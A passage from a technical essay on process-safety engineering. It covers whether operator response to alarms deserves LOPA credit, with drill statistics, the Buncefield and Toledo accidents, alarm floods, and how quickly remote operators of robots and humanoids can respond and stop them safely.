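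Operators can be pooled even if some are much better than others. Anyone on the staff could be on duty when the alarm sounds, so a LOPA needs the average over the staff. A random sample estimates that average, provided it includes nights, weekends and stand-ins.

Pooling alarms is harder to defend, because the credit belongs to one alarm in one accident sequence. The sites described all the responses as "the same", but their results were all zeros, from samples too small to show a difference. Responses did differ in the Halden simulator, where crews always isolated a relief valve that was stuck open but never noticed a leaking one in time. A site that pools alarms should therefore group them by what the operator sees as well as by which valve the operator turns.

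Bridges and Clark's sampling example illustrates the risk. A unit has 20 operators and 130 credited alarms, or 2,600 operator-alarm pairs. Testing every pair once a year at 10 minutes each would take about 22 hours per operator. If the unit treats all the alarms as one group, it can test 131 random pairs instead, in about one hour per operator, and it passes with up to seven failures. This is a sound test of the average, since a unit with a true failure rate of 10% would pass only about 4% of the time.

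If operators fail half the time on 13 of the 130 alarms and never on the others, the average failure rate is 5%. The unit then passes about two times in three, and all 130 alarms keep their credit, including the 13 that should get almost none. Bridges and Clark's alternative is to sort the alarms into ten groups of 13 and test 91 pairs from each. This takes seven or eight hours per operator and is much more likely to expose a bad group.

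### Allowing for stress

Operators make more errors when the danger is real, so Bridges and Clark double the failure rate observed in drills, using the SPAR-H multiplier for high stress.

Because the observed failure rate in this study is zero, the doubling has to apply to the upper limit. For all 98 tests, that raises the limit from 3% to 6%, and adding the equipment's 0.045 gives a PFD of about 0.10 for the whole layer. The pooled data therefore just about support the standard credit, provided that pooling across three companies is acceptable and operators always notice the alarm. For a single alarm, it would take 59 drills without a failure to keep the operator's doubled limit within 0.1, before any allowance for equipment.

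For the 131-test sample, Bridges and Clark halve the number of failures allowed, so that four or more disqualify the alarms. This is slightly too lenient. A unit that fails 5% of drills, and so 10% of real alarms after doubling, would still pass about one time in ten. Allowing at most two failures would reduce its chance of passing to about 4%.

A multiplier of two is reasonable for a clear alarm with a practised response and time to spare. With SPAR-H's factor of 5 for extreme stress, the limit from the pooled data would be 15%, and the credit would no longer be valid. Misleading readings, as in the harder Halden tasks, can raise the failure rate even more than stress does. Bridges and Clark prefer doubling the failure rate to doubling the response times, which would raise the slowest average in the study to 14 minutes and leave only one minute of the 15-minute limit to notice the alarm.

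### What American law requires of nuclear operators

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a US reactor operator must pass an operating test every year and complete a retraining programme, with a written examination, at least every two years. The programme covers 27 plant manoeuvres and faults, where they apply to the design. Operators practise twelve every year, including losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater, and the other fifteen every two years. They can use a simulator for any they don't perform at the plant. The Halden crews, by comparison, had trained for their feedwater accident once every six years.

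Bridges and Clark cite this law as a precedent for testing each operator on critical alarms every year. The law requires slightly less, since the annual test covers "a comprehensive sample" of the required abilities. This gives some support to sampling, but the sampled test is in addition to the yearly and two-yearly practice.

The law also requires operators who have worked fewer than seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a calendar quarter to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls. A chemical plant that credits operator response could adopt a similar rule for stand-ins at little cost.

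Simulator drills take much more time than the card drills. Bridges and Clark mention a nuclear plant that gives each operator about 200 hours of refresher training a year, 60 of them spent demonstrating responses to critical alarms. On a simulator the operator also has to notice the alarm and work out what it means, which the index card made unnecessary. Few chemical plants could justify 60 hours, but their one-hour sample is far less evidence for the same kind of claim.

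### Testing the equipment, controlling changes and auditing

Operator drills don't test the sensor or the valve, so the site has to test these separately. For a part that fails unnoticed at a rate of λ per year and is tested every T years, the average PFD is roughly λT/2. A flow meter that fails once in 50 years has a PFD of 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with a test every five years. Feeding a false signal into the transmitter without warning would test the display and the operator's attention together, but could confuse the shift. If the unit is running, the operator usually has to stop before closing the valve, so the valve itself has to be tested at the next shutdown.

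An alarm that is switched off or hidden gives no protection. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 has an average PFD of about 0.145 if its alarm is out of service for 18 days a year. The slides in the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024) recommend that only system administrators be able to silence, shelve or remove an alarm with a SIL rating, and that people who know the process take part in any change to it. Restricting removal and shelving also makes sense for alarms with a credit of ten. Silencing should not be restricted in the same way, because a horn that nobody in the control room can stop will distract the operator from responding.

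A change elsewhere in the plant can also invalidate the credit. If the company fits a larger pump to the storage tank from the earlier example, and the level rises at 15 mm a minute instead of 10, the time to overflow drops from 30 minutes to 20. The operator may use only half of that, or 10 minutes, so the 14-minute response is too slow. A review that looks only at alarm changes would miss this. The person who approves the pump needs to know that a credited alarm depends on the filling rate, which is one reason to keep the original justification where engineers will find it.

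Bridges and colleagues want an audit of the drills, procedures and training after the first year and then every five years. Five years is a long gap, because if a tenth of the operators leave each year, about four in ten will be new by the next audit. Sites can watch some indicators between audits. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) covers two, the number of critical alarms per operator hour and the alarms that stay on.

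Bridges also allows a site to replace drills with expert judgement after the first year or two. That would save time, but drills give operators practice as well. In the error-rate formula of Bridges and colleagues, practising every two years instead of every year would alone raise a typical operator's own PFD above 0.1.

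## Alarm overload and accidents in which the response failed

The drills in the previous section gave an operator one alarm at a time, on a card, while nothing else was going wrong. In a real upset, a single fault can raise dozens of alarms, and the credited alarm arrives among them. If a pump stops, for example, the flow drops, the vessel it feeds runs low and the vessel it draws from fills up. Each of these readings may have its own alarm, often with a second one at a more extreme value, and a reading that hovers around its alarm set point sets off the same alarm repeatedly.

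Nuisance alarms also weaken the layer in quieter periods, because operators learn to expect that the next alarm is harmless too.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

Alarm standards measure load by the number of alarms each operator receives in ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, a long-run average of about one is likely to be acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood, and an alarm system should be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. IEC 62682 uses the same benchmarks. EEMUA Publication 191 has a separate scale for the period after a major upset. On that scale, 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes is hard to cope with, and above 100 the operator will probably stop using the alarm system.

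The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) applied these benchmarks to a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, where two workers died in 2022. The refinery's figures in the next table come from the CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

| Measure | Benchmark | Refinery in January 2022 | Refinery on the day of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1, at most about 2 | 0.8 | 42 |
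| Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | Under about 1% | 0.18% | 69% |
| Highest count in ten minutes, evening shift before the fire | Above 100 is excessive | – | 281 |

The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group whose guidelines CSB quotes, puts the human limit at about ten alarms in ten minutes. In the card drills, a correct response took between 2.2 and 7 minutes on average, so an operator working without a pause could complete only one to four in that time. A limit of ten is realistic only if most of the alarms need no more than a glance.

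The Halden simulator results can't show how quickly failures increase with the alarm rate alone, because extra faults and misleading readings also made the tasks harder.

### Buncefield, where the alarms never sounded

An operator can't respond to an alarm that doesn't sound, even in a control room with few other alarms. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 03:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, but the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms (user, high and high-high) all depended on its reading, which stayed below their set points, so none of them sounded.

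A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. Contractors had installed it without the padlock that held its test lever in the working position, because they apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering. Petrol began to spill at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. These details come from the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which draws on the joint investigation by HSE and the Environment Agency.

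The tank overflowed 152 minutes after the gauge stuck. That is longer than any of the minimum times in the section on response time, but the supervisors could not use it because nothing alerted them. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm if a tank's level stood still while fuel was arriving. Such an alarm could have given the supervisors up to two and a half hours to act.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance. That is about 50 times a year, whereas a LOPA team using the lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system would assume about 0.1 failures a year. Supervisors had sometimes freed the gauge by raising it and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it stuck.

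The supervisors also used the alarms to control ordinary filling. Each of the eight used the set points differently. They sometimes let the level pass the high alarm and, when storage was short, the high-high alarm as well. An alarm that operators expect to hear during a normal fill is part of the tank's control, so crediting it as protection against a failure of that control would count the same gauge and the same person twice.

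The supervisors also lacked the information to notice the problem another way. Their screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Shortly before the explosion, the pipeline's flow rate rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them. Even with a working gauge, an alarm set to leave 30 minutes to respond at the lower rate would have left only 18 at the higher one.

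### Milford Haven and Toledo, where alarms were lost among others

At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, an electrical storm upset several units on 24 July 1994, and staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the control-room screens gave no overview of the process. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective.

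The Toledo fire is the better documented case. On the morning of 20 September 2022, a leak forced the refinery to shut down one of its units. The alarm flood began at about 7:00 and continued, apart from two ten-minute periods, until the fire at 18:46. The console recorded 3,712 alarms in those twelve hours, or about one every 12 seconds.

At 17:41 a vessel that collected naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, was nearly full. One control-room operator told another to open a valve and send naphtha to a different unit, where it entered a tower. Workers had closed the tower's bottom outlet that afternoon, so the tower filled until naphtha ran through a bypass into a drum that normally held only fuel gas for the refinery's furnaces. Two brothers working in the field tried to empty the drum and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited, and the fire killed them both.

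The next table follows the alarms that could have warned the control room.

| Time | Alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 17:53 | High level in the tower, from two sensors | An operator shelved both at 18:06 |
| 18:10 | High level in the drum | An operator radioed the field workers at 18:16, and they began to drain it |
| 18:15 | High-high level in the drum, from a radar sensor | An operator acknowledged it at 18:21 |
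| – | High-high level in the drum, from a pressure-based sensor | Never sounded, because the sensor's calibration was for a liquid about as dense as water and it read about 67% with the drum full of naphtha |
| 18:30 | Flammable gas near the drum | Never sounded in the control room, because a configuration error had disabled it |
| 18:30 | High flow from the gas plant to the drum | Sounded 22 times in one minute; CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it |

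Toledo therefore had failures of both equipment and human response. The two silent alarms count toward the equipment's share of the PFD, because they would not have sounded even in a calmer control room. Proof tests with the right liquid density, and a check that every credited alarm was enabled, could have caught these faults. The other alarms worked, and the failure was in how people responded to them.

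The tower alarms gave the operators 16 minutes before naphtha reached the drum, and they could have stopped it from the control room by closing the valve they had opened. By the usual rules that is enough time for a simple response with a written guide, so a tower alarm had the strongest case for a credit, but an operator shelved it. The drum alarm was much less useful because the drum went from 10% to 85% full in five minutes, and a furnace was smoking ten minutes after the first drum alarm. Half of that time is five minutes, and Bridges and colleagues want more than five even for a response made entirely from the control room.

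The refinery's hazard studies listed operator response to the tower's alarms as a safeguard. But the operators had opened the valve on purpose, so responding to the alarm meant reversing their own decision. A credit for operator response is doubtful in that situation, even without a flood of alarms. The refinery also had no written response to a high level in the drum. Operators usually radioed the field workers to drain it, and they did the same that evening. The valve stayed open until 19:04, 18 minutes after the fire started.

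In 2019 the same valve had let naphtha into the same drum during another upset. Operators closed it before the liquid reached the furnaces, but the refinery did not add automatic protection afterward. Before the unit was built, a design team may have deleted a function that would have closed the valve when the tower level was high. A comment in the project documents called the function good design but unnecessary, because the company's standard LOPA required only the relief valve. The relief valve protected the tower from bursting but could not stop an overflow through the bypass.

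CSB concluded that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators. Good evidence supports this, including one operator's account of feeling overwhelmed, but the flood was not the only cause. The unit had no simulator, operators often had little experience of upsets when they qualified, and nobody had prepared them for naphtha in the drum. A PFD can't be estimated from one accident, and nobody knows how the same operators would have performed with a tenth of the alarms.

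### Reducing the flood

Many of the alarms at Toledo were repeats. Between 17:30 and 18:45 the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six sources produced 47% of them. Engineers can reduce repeats with a deadband, which stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well clear of the set point, or with a short delay before an alarm sounds or clears. They can also have the system suppress alarms that are irrelevant while a unit is shut down.

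The CSB thinks fuller use of these methods would have made the alarm flood more manageable. The counts support this, but they also show that filtering has limits.

| Alarms between 17:30 and 18:45 | Total | Average in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 765 | 102 |
| Each of the six worst sources sounds only once | 410 | 55 |
| Every source sounds only once | 203 | 27 |

Even without repeats, the operators would have faced alarms at nearly three times the flood threshold. Two operators sharing the work equally would still have had about 14 alarms each in ten minutes. Getting below ten would have required suppressing new, genuine alarms or removing the upset that caused them. CSB also makes the case for removing the upset. A shutdown, or a switch to circulating liquid inside the unit, would probably have given the operators time to find the open valve. The refinery had no clear guidance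 on when to do either, and a long alarm flood could serve as the trigger.

Alarm suppression also has to keep the alarms that help operators find the cause. The most frequent alarm that evening, for high flow into the drum, was the best clue on the screen to the source of the naphtha. A filter that suppressed alarms for sounding too often would have hidden it.

An AI assistant that sorts alarms or advises operators would have to do more than reduce the number of alarms. At Toledo, it would have had to connect the high flow with a valve that an operator had opened 49 minutes earlier, and recommend closing it. The relevant measure in a trial is how often operators take the right action in time, compared with operators who have the same alarms and no assistant, rather than how many alarms the assistant hides. In a LOPA, the assistant would also be part of every alarm layer whose alarms pass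 through it, so one bad ranking rule could defeat several layers at once.

### How fuel depots claimed credit for their operators

After Buncefield, companies storing petrol and similar fuels in Britain sent LOPA studies of tank overfill to HSE. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) covers 15 of them, seven in detail. Eleven of the 15 relied on two alarms that each needed a person to act, one from the tank gauge and one from a separate high-high sensor. The other four had the gauge alarm and an automatic trip that closed the inlet valve.

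Companies usually took the operator's probability of failure on demand, 0.1, from the tables in IEC 61511 and gave no evidence that it fitted their site. Many did not show that their protection layers were independent, and the same level sensor or controller often appeared in two of them. The operators expected to respond to the alarms were commonly running the filling as well. In the detailed reviews, companies claimed credit for operator response in several ways.

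| Company | PFD claimed | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 for each of two alarm layers, made up of 0.1 for the equipment and 0.1 for the operator | Reasonable as a minimum if the layers are truly independent, but neither 0.1 had evidence behind it |
| B | 0.079 for the gauge, its alarms and the supervisor | A little low for a system not built to IEC 61511 |
| F | 0.1 for the control system, alarms and operator together | The company should separate the operator from the equipment, and it had already counted a gauge failure as the initiating event |
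| G | 0.3 for the gauge alarms | Reasonable for an operator with no other tasks, but the company had already counted the gauge failure |

The most telling comment is on Company G, where the reviewers thought 0.3 was reasonable for an operator with nothing else to do. That is three times the usual value, and it includes no allowance for a busy control room.

Only one of the studies tested how much its result depended on its assumptions. Company A concluded that its existing protection was sufficient, but changing one assumption would make overfills about eight times as frequent. If its two layers are independent and the operator contributes 0.1 to each layer's PFD, their joint PFD is 0.036. If the operator contributes 0.5, each layer's PFD rises to 0.55 and the joint PFD to 0.30.

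Some studies also multiplied human error probabilities to get implausibly low initiating frequencies. For a ship arriving with too much kerosene, Company A multiplied 25 deliveries a year by 0.001 for excess fuel, 0.001 for a failed third-party check and 0.1 for an operator who did not notice, which gives one event in 400,000 years. The study may also have counted the same operator a second time in the first alarm layer.

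Company B used HEART, the human error technique mentioned in HSE's alarm guidance, to estimate a 4.8% chance of miscalculating the free space in the tank on each transfer. Company A had used 0.1% for a similar task. Chambers and colleagues considered Company B's figure reasonable because the analysis accounted for site conditions.

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement SIL-rated system, typically one that closes the inlet valve automatically. The reviewers thought this was a good position, given the weaknesses in the numbers.

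*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) later explained that HSE refuses credit for an operator who uses a valve or switch that belongs to another layer, relies on the control system's own sensor and display, or has other demands on their time. Taken literally, the last condition would exclude almost every control-room operator, since few have only one alarm to wait for. A second person who takes no part in the filling and has the authority to stop it would meet the condition more easily. HSE also asks for verifiable evidence, such as descriptions of the tasks and the procedures behind them.

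### When a site can claim 0.1

These accidents and studies support the serious objection that the standard PFD credit of 0.1 assumes a calm control room, while the alarm is most likely to sound during an upset. Defenders reply that only sites with measured alarm performance should claim this credit. Poorly managed systems would then get a PFD of 0.5 or no credit, as some consultants already recommend.

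Measurement is necessary, but the usual measurements would not have caught the problem at Toledo. The console met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022. On the day before the fire, it averaged fewer than two alarms per ten minutes and was in flood for 0.69% of the ten-minute periods. On the day of the fire, it was in flood for 99 periods. If a 30-day month had no other floods, those 99 periods would be 2.3% of the total. That is above the 1% target but below the refinery's figure for August, when its performance fell in the middle of BP's three grades.

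A monthly figure gives the share of time spent in flood, whereas a LOPA needs the share of *demands* that arrive during one. If q is that share, the operator's PFD averages out in the same way as the earlier mix of calm and stressed responses:

$$\mathrm{PFD}_{\text{operator}} = (1 - q)\,p_{\text{calm}} + q\,p_{\text{flood}}$$

With illustrative values of 0.05 in calm conditions and 0.5 in a flood, the results are as follows.

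| Share of demands that arrive in a flood | Operator's average PFD |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 |
| 11% | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.28 |

If the upsets that cause alarm floods also cause the demands, a site that is in flood 1% of the time may belong on the last row, even though it looks safe on the first. The operator's PFD exceeds 0.1 once more than about one demand in nine arrives during a flood, and the limit is reached sooner if equipment failures also count toward the 0.1.

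A site's performance during upsets is therefore the relevant evidence for crediting operator response. ISA-18.2 recommends analysing measures of individual alarm floods, such as their number, length and peak rate, but sets no limits, so CSB asked the ISA to add targets. The Toledo refinery's new owner has since adopted the EEMUA guidance on upsets. According to CSB, it now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

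An analyst can also ask the question separately for each row of the LOPA, using the alarm log from past upsets or a simulation to estimate how many other alarms the same initiating event raises while the operator still has time to act. On the batch reactor, a blocked strainer in the cooling-water line might raise only a few, so the low-flow alarm could keep its factor of ten. A power failure that stops the cooling pumps and half the site's other equipment also cuts off the water, but the low-flow alarm would arrive in a flood of others and should get little or no credit.

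## Which robot hazards leave time for a remote operator

Companies that run delivery robots, driverless vehicles or warehouse robots often have remote operators who help when a machine can't continue. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps for remote driving. The vehicle sends a notification, and the operator checks and confirms it, connects, assesses the situation, sends driving commands and guides the vehicle to a point where it can continue alone. Each of these steps has a counterpart in a plant operator's response to an alarm.

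| In the plant | With a remotely supervised robot | What an analyst has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cameras, joint sensors and temperature sensors on the robot | Whether the fault can also disable the sensor |
| Alarm | Request for help or fault message | Whether the message indicates danger or only a stalled task |
| Control room | Remote centre | Whether someone is free to answer |
| Valve | Command sent back by radio to the robot's computer and motors | Whether the command still works after the fault |
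| Colleague out in the plant | Person near the robot, or staff sent to it | How long the trip takes |
| Safety instrumented system | Safe stop by the robot's own equipment | Whether it works without the remote centre |

Robots often request help because they are stuck, not because anyone is in danger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates a high chance of failing its task. In a trial, ten people played a memory-card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs, and both the people and the robots did better than with the next best methods. But the estimate doesn't cover physical harm. A robot with a good chance of finishing its task would send no request, even with a person in its path. A LOPA credit needs a message tied to the hazard, as the low-flow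 alarm on the batch reactor is tied to the loss of cooling water.

A remote operator's response is also less independent of the original failure. A plant operator can close a different valve from the one that failed, but a remote operator usually has to act through the robot's own computer and motors. On 15 January 2026, a Coco delivery robot stood on railway tracks in Miami for about 15 minutes before a passenger train destroyed it. A witness quoted by NDTV said that a delivery worker had phoned Coco before the train came. Nobody was hurt, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). Coco blamed a rare hardware failure and said its robots "are monitored in real time by human safety pilots", according to Futurism's *On the Rails*.

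Fifteen minutes would meet many of the minimum times for plant operators to respond to an alarm. But if the hardware had failed, a remote operator could not have driven the robot off the tracks. The useful action was to call the railway to stop the trains, so the written response for a stalled robot should start with the railway's emergency number and the location of the crossing.

### How quickly remote operators respond

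A robot moving at 1.5 m/s reaches a stationary person 3 m away in 2 seconds. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed that the machinery standard ISO 13855 assumes, they meet in about one second. Bridges and colleagues want 5 minutes for a response from a plant control room. To give a remote operator that long, the robot would have to raise the alarm 450 m from a stationary person.

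Remote operators may need much less than 5 minutes, so measured times are a fairer test. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) is the most relevant study for robots that ask for advice. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 sat at a three-screen workstation and solved six recorded traffic situations in which an automated car had asked for help. They classified an obstacle, drew a path or placed points on the road. Their times were measured from accepting the request to submitting the answer.

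*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) timed how long an operator took to gain control of a stopped robot arm through a haptic device, a hand controller that transmits forces. The operator then completed the bolting task in 19 of 20 trials. In the failed trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice.

Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) reports a test in which a reading task distracted the remote driver of a real 40-tonne automated truck. Its figures are the delays added by the distraction, not total response times. For comparison, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of drivers who sit in the car and take over from its automation.

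| Source | What the clock measured | Time | Distance covered at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* | Takeover by a driver in the car | 2.72 s on average; study means from 0.69 to 19.79 s | 4 m |
| *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* | Stopping the arm to having control of it | 3–10 s | 4.5–15 m |
| Newcastle University | Extra time to react when distracted | 5.3 s | 8 m more |
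| Newcastle University | Extra time to decide when distracted | 4.2 s | 6 m more |
| Nick and colleagues | Accepting a request to answering it | Means of 28, 34 and 36 s, depending on the method | 42–54 m |

All of these times are far too long to protect a person 3 m away, except those of the quickest drivers already sitting in the car. The Karlsruhe times are probably optimistic, because the participants had no other duties, received each new request three to eight seconds after finishing the last, and became faster as the same six scenes were repeated. Times also varied a lot. For the slowest method, the standard deviation was 15 seconds, so an answer two standard deviations above the mean would take about 66 seconds.

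Companies report faster answers. In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies with automated vehicles replied to questions from the US senator Edward Markey about their remote staff. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said the average time between a request and the advice was "a matter of seconds". That average covers both simple checks, such as whether the car is clean, and paths around obstacles. To credit an operator's response, an analyst needs the slowest times for the particular type of request, which Waymo did not give.

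*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the car had to correct the remote driver. Late and harsh braking were common, and the first 200 km of experience mattered most for learning to drive safely. According to earlier work cited by Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) in *Introducing ROADS*, requiring a remote takeover within seconds at high speed is unsafe, and a takeover is acceptable only below about 10 miles an hour or after the vehicle has pulled over. None of these studies involved a walking robot, which is harder to control than a car because it can also fall.

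### Hazards that leave seconds and hazards that leave minutes

Suppose a wheeled robot has stopped in a bad place. The operator notices the message within 1 minute and needs 66 seconds to assess it and answer. The robot then takes 40 seconds to drive 20 m at 0.5 m/s. Radio delay adds 0.1 to 0.3 seconds on average and half a second in the worst reported case, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The response takes a little under 3 minutes in total, before any wait for a free operator. Under the half rule, the hazard has to leave about 6 minutes. Under the 5-minute minimum for control rooms, it has to leave 10 minutes, unless the company has timed its operators in drills.

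The next table applies this to several hazards. Its speeds, temperatures and train times are illustrative.

| Hazard | Time available | What a remote operator could do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person 3 m away | 2 s, or 1 s if the person walks towards it | Send a stop command | No credit |
| Robot arm closing on a hand | Under 1 s | Send a stop command | No credit |
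| Walking robot losing its balance beside someone | About 1 s | Nothing useful | No credit |
| Robot stopped on a level crossing with a train every 30 minutes | 0–30 min | Call the railway, then move the robot | No tenfold credit |
| Battery warming by 1 °C a minute, alarm 20 °C below the limit | 20 min, or 6 min if the rate doubles every 2 minutes | Stop the charging, move the robot away from people | Possible if the rate is steady; otherwise an automatic cut-off |
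| Robot blocking a fire lane | Until a fire engine needs the lane | Move the robot or send someone | Possible if the message comes when the robot stops |
| Robot standing beside a person who has fallen | Minutes | Keep the robot still and call an ambulance | Possible for getting help, but not for preventing the fall |
| Walking robot standing still with 30 minutes of battery left | 30 min | Make it sit down, or send someone to support it | Possible |

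The level crossing is the easiest case to misjudge, because the average time is long. If the robot stalls at a random moment between trains 30 minutes apart, the average wait for the next train is 15 minutes, but one time in six it is less than 5. A response that always takes 3 minutes comes too late one time in ten, even if the operator never makes a mistake. That uses up the whole PFD of 0.1. The operator actually has even less time, because the train needs time to brake. On a line with one train every two hours, the same response would be late only 2.5% of the time, and the operator's reliability would matter more.

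In the fire lane case, the robot has to alert the remote centre when it stalls. If the centre learns of the problem only when a fire engine is on its way, the operator may have a few minutes at most. Responding promptly to every blocked lane shortens the time when a fire could break out while the lane is blocked.

If a person has fallen, the robot may not be able to tell whether they are hurt, resting or trapped against it, so its message may be vague and leave the operator to work out which. Keeping the robot still is usually the safest immediate action, but it is harmful if the robot is lying on the person. The written response procedure has to separate these cases, and the operator needs a camera view that includes the ground next to the robot.

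### The safe stop as the protection layer

When a hazard leaves only seconds, the robot's own equipment has to detect the person and stop the robot. The remote operator can then find out what happened and get the robot moving again, but this response cannot be credited as protection against the collision.

Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe if nobody answers a request for remote help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Senator Markey that its requests are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. An alert after a collision should reach Waymo's staff in about a tenth of a second, but the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. Motional's cars stop and wait, and the company may send staff to the vehicle if nobody can solve the problem remotely. Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, but only from a standstill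 and at no more than 10 miles an hour.

These are the companies' own accounts of their designs. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025. The audit covered training and working practices, and whether the work counts as assistance rather than driving, so it is not evidence of how reliably the cars stop.

In a LOPA, the difference affects how reliable the automatic stop has to be. If a company credited its remote operators with a tenfold reduction in collision risk, it could build the stop to one SIL lower, as on the batch reactor. But the operators can't act within 2 seconds, so nothing would make up for the weaker stop.

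The remote operator can also cause an accident. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, US crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The companies say in their letters that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but this one did not. An analyst should therefore list wrong advice as an initiating event, with the vehicle's own checks as a possible layer against it.

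Stopping can create a hazard, such as a car standing in a fast lane. Markey's office objects that a vehicle may not always be able to leave the road without help. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 staff had used it only in training. A robot halted on a railway line has not reached a safe stop, because it still endangers people on the train. Designers can reduce this risk by having the robot enter a crossing only when the far side is clear. For the remaining cases, the analyst can give the stalled robot its own row in the LOPA and assess whether a remote operator has enough time to respond.

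### Walking robots that fall when the power is cut

A wheeled robot or a fixed arm can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors and applying its brakes. A two-legged robot that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines whether a robot would survive an emergency stop. Its emergency stop starts a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable posture.

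The machinery standard EN 60204-1 divides stops into three categories. Category 0 removes power at once, Category 1 removes it after a controlled halt, and Category 2 keeps it on after the halt. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) tentatively compares a humanoid's controlled stop to Category 1, but leaves the classification open until someone has verified when the robot finally loses power. Category 2 seems a closer match for a robot that needs power to remain standing.

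Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, as it moved cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 m. A light curtain, a set of beams that detects a person crossing them, guarded the open side. If someone broke a beam, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for everything up to the point where the command leaves the controller, but they have no such figure for the robot's balancing software or the ordinary computer that runs it.

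A comparable Siemens emergency stop that cuts power through switches has a total dangerous failure rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 15,000 years. The humanoid has no equivalent for the switches, so the whole chain has no calculated failure rate, however good the light curtain is.

The mechanical stop takes another 0.3 to 1 second, and a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step first. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the ordinary radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The total rises to about 1.3 seconds if the delay reaches the 192 milliseconds that the system allows before it treats the link as lost.

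Suppose the robot and the person start 3 m apart and approach each other at 1.5 and 1.6 m/s, and the robot slows steadily over its final second. With the ordinary radio delay, they cover about 2.7 m in total before the robot stops. With the longest delay they would cover 3.2 m, so the robot would still be moving when they met. The automatic stop is barely fast enough with the ordinary delay, and a remote operator could not stop the robot in time.

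Ding and colleagues interrupted a robot's radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. By the formula used for the alarm drills, twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

Larger samples exist only in simulation. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trained a stopping controller for the same kind of robot and tested it from 179,650 simulated starting positions that differed from those in its training. The controller succeeded from 96.4% of them, failing about one time in 28. At one stop a week, it would fail almost twice a year. A safety function used that often should be rated by its failure rate per hour instead of its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

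During a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. The robot must choose within a fraction of a second, so a remote operator's stop button should start the robot's own stopping routine rather than cut the power. Until such routines are reliable, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking speed and treating balance failures as fall hazards that need physical protection, which can mean keeping people farther away than the robot is tall.

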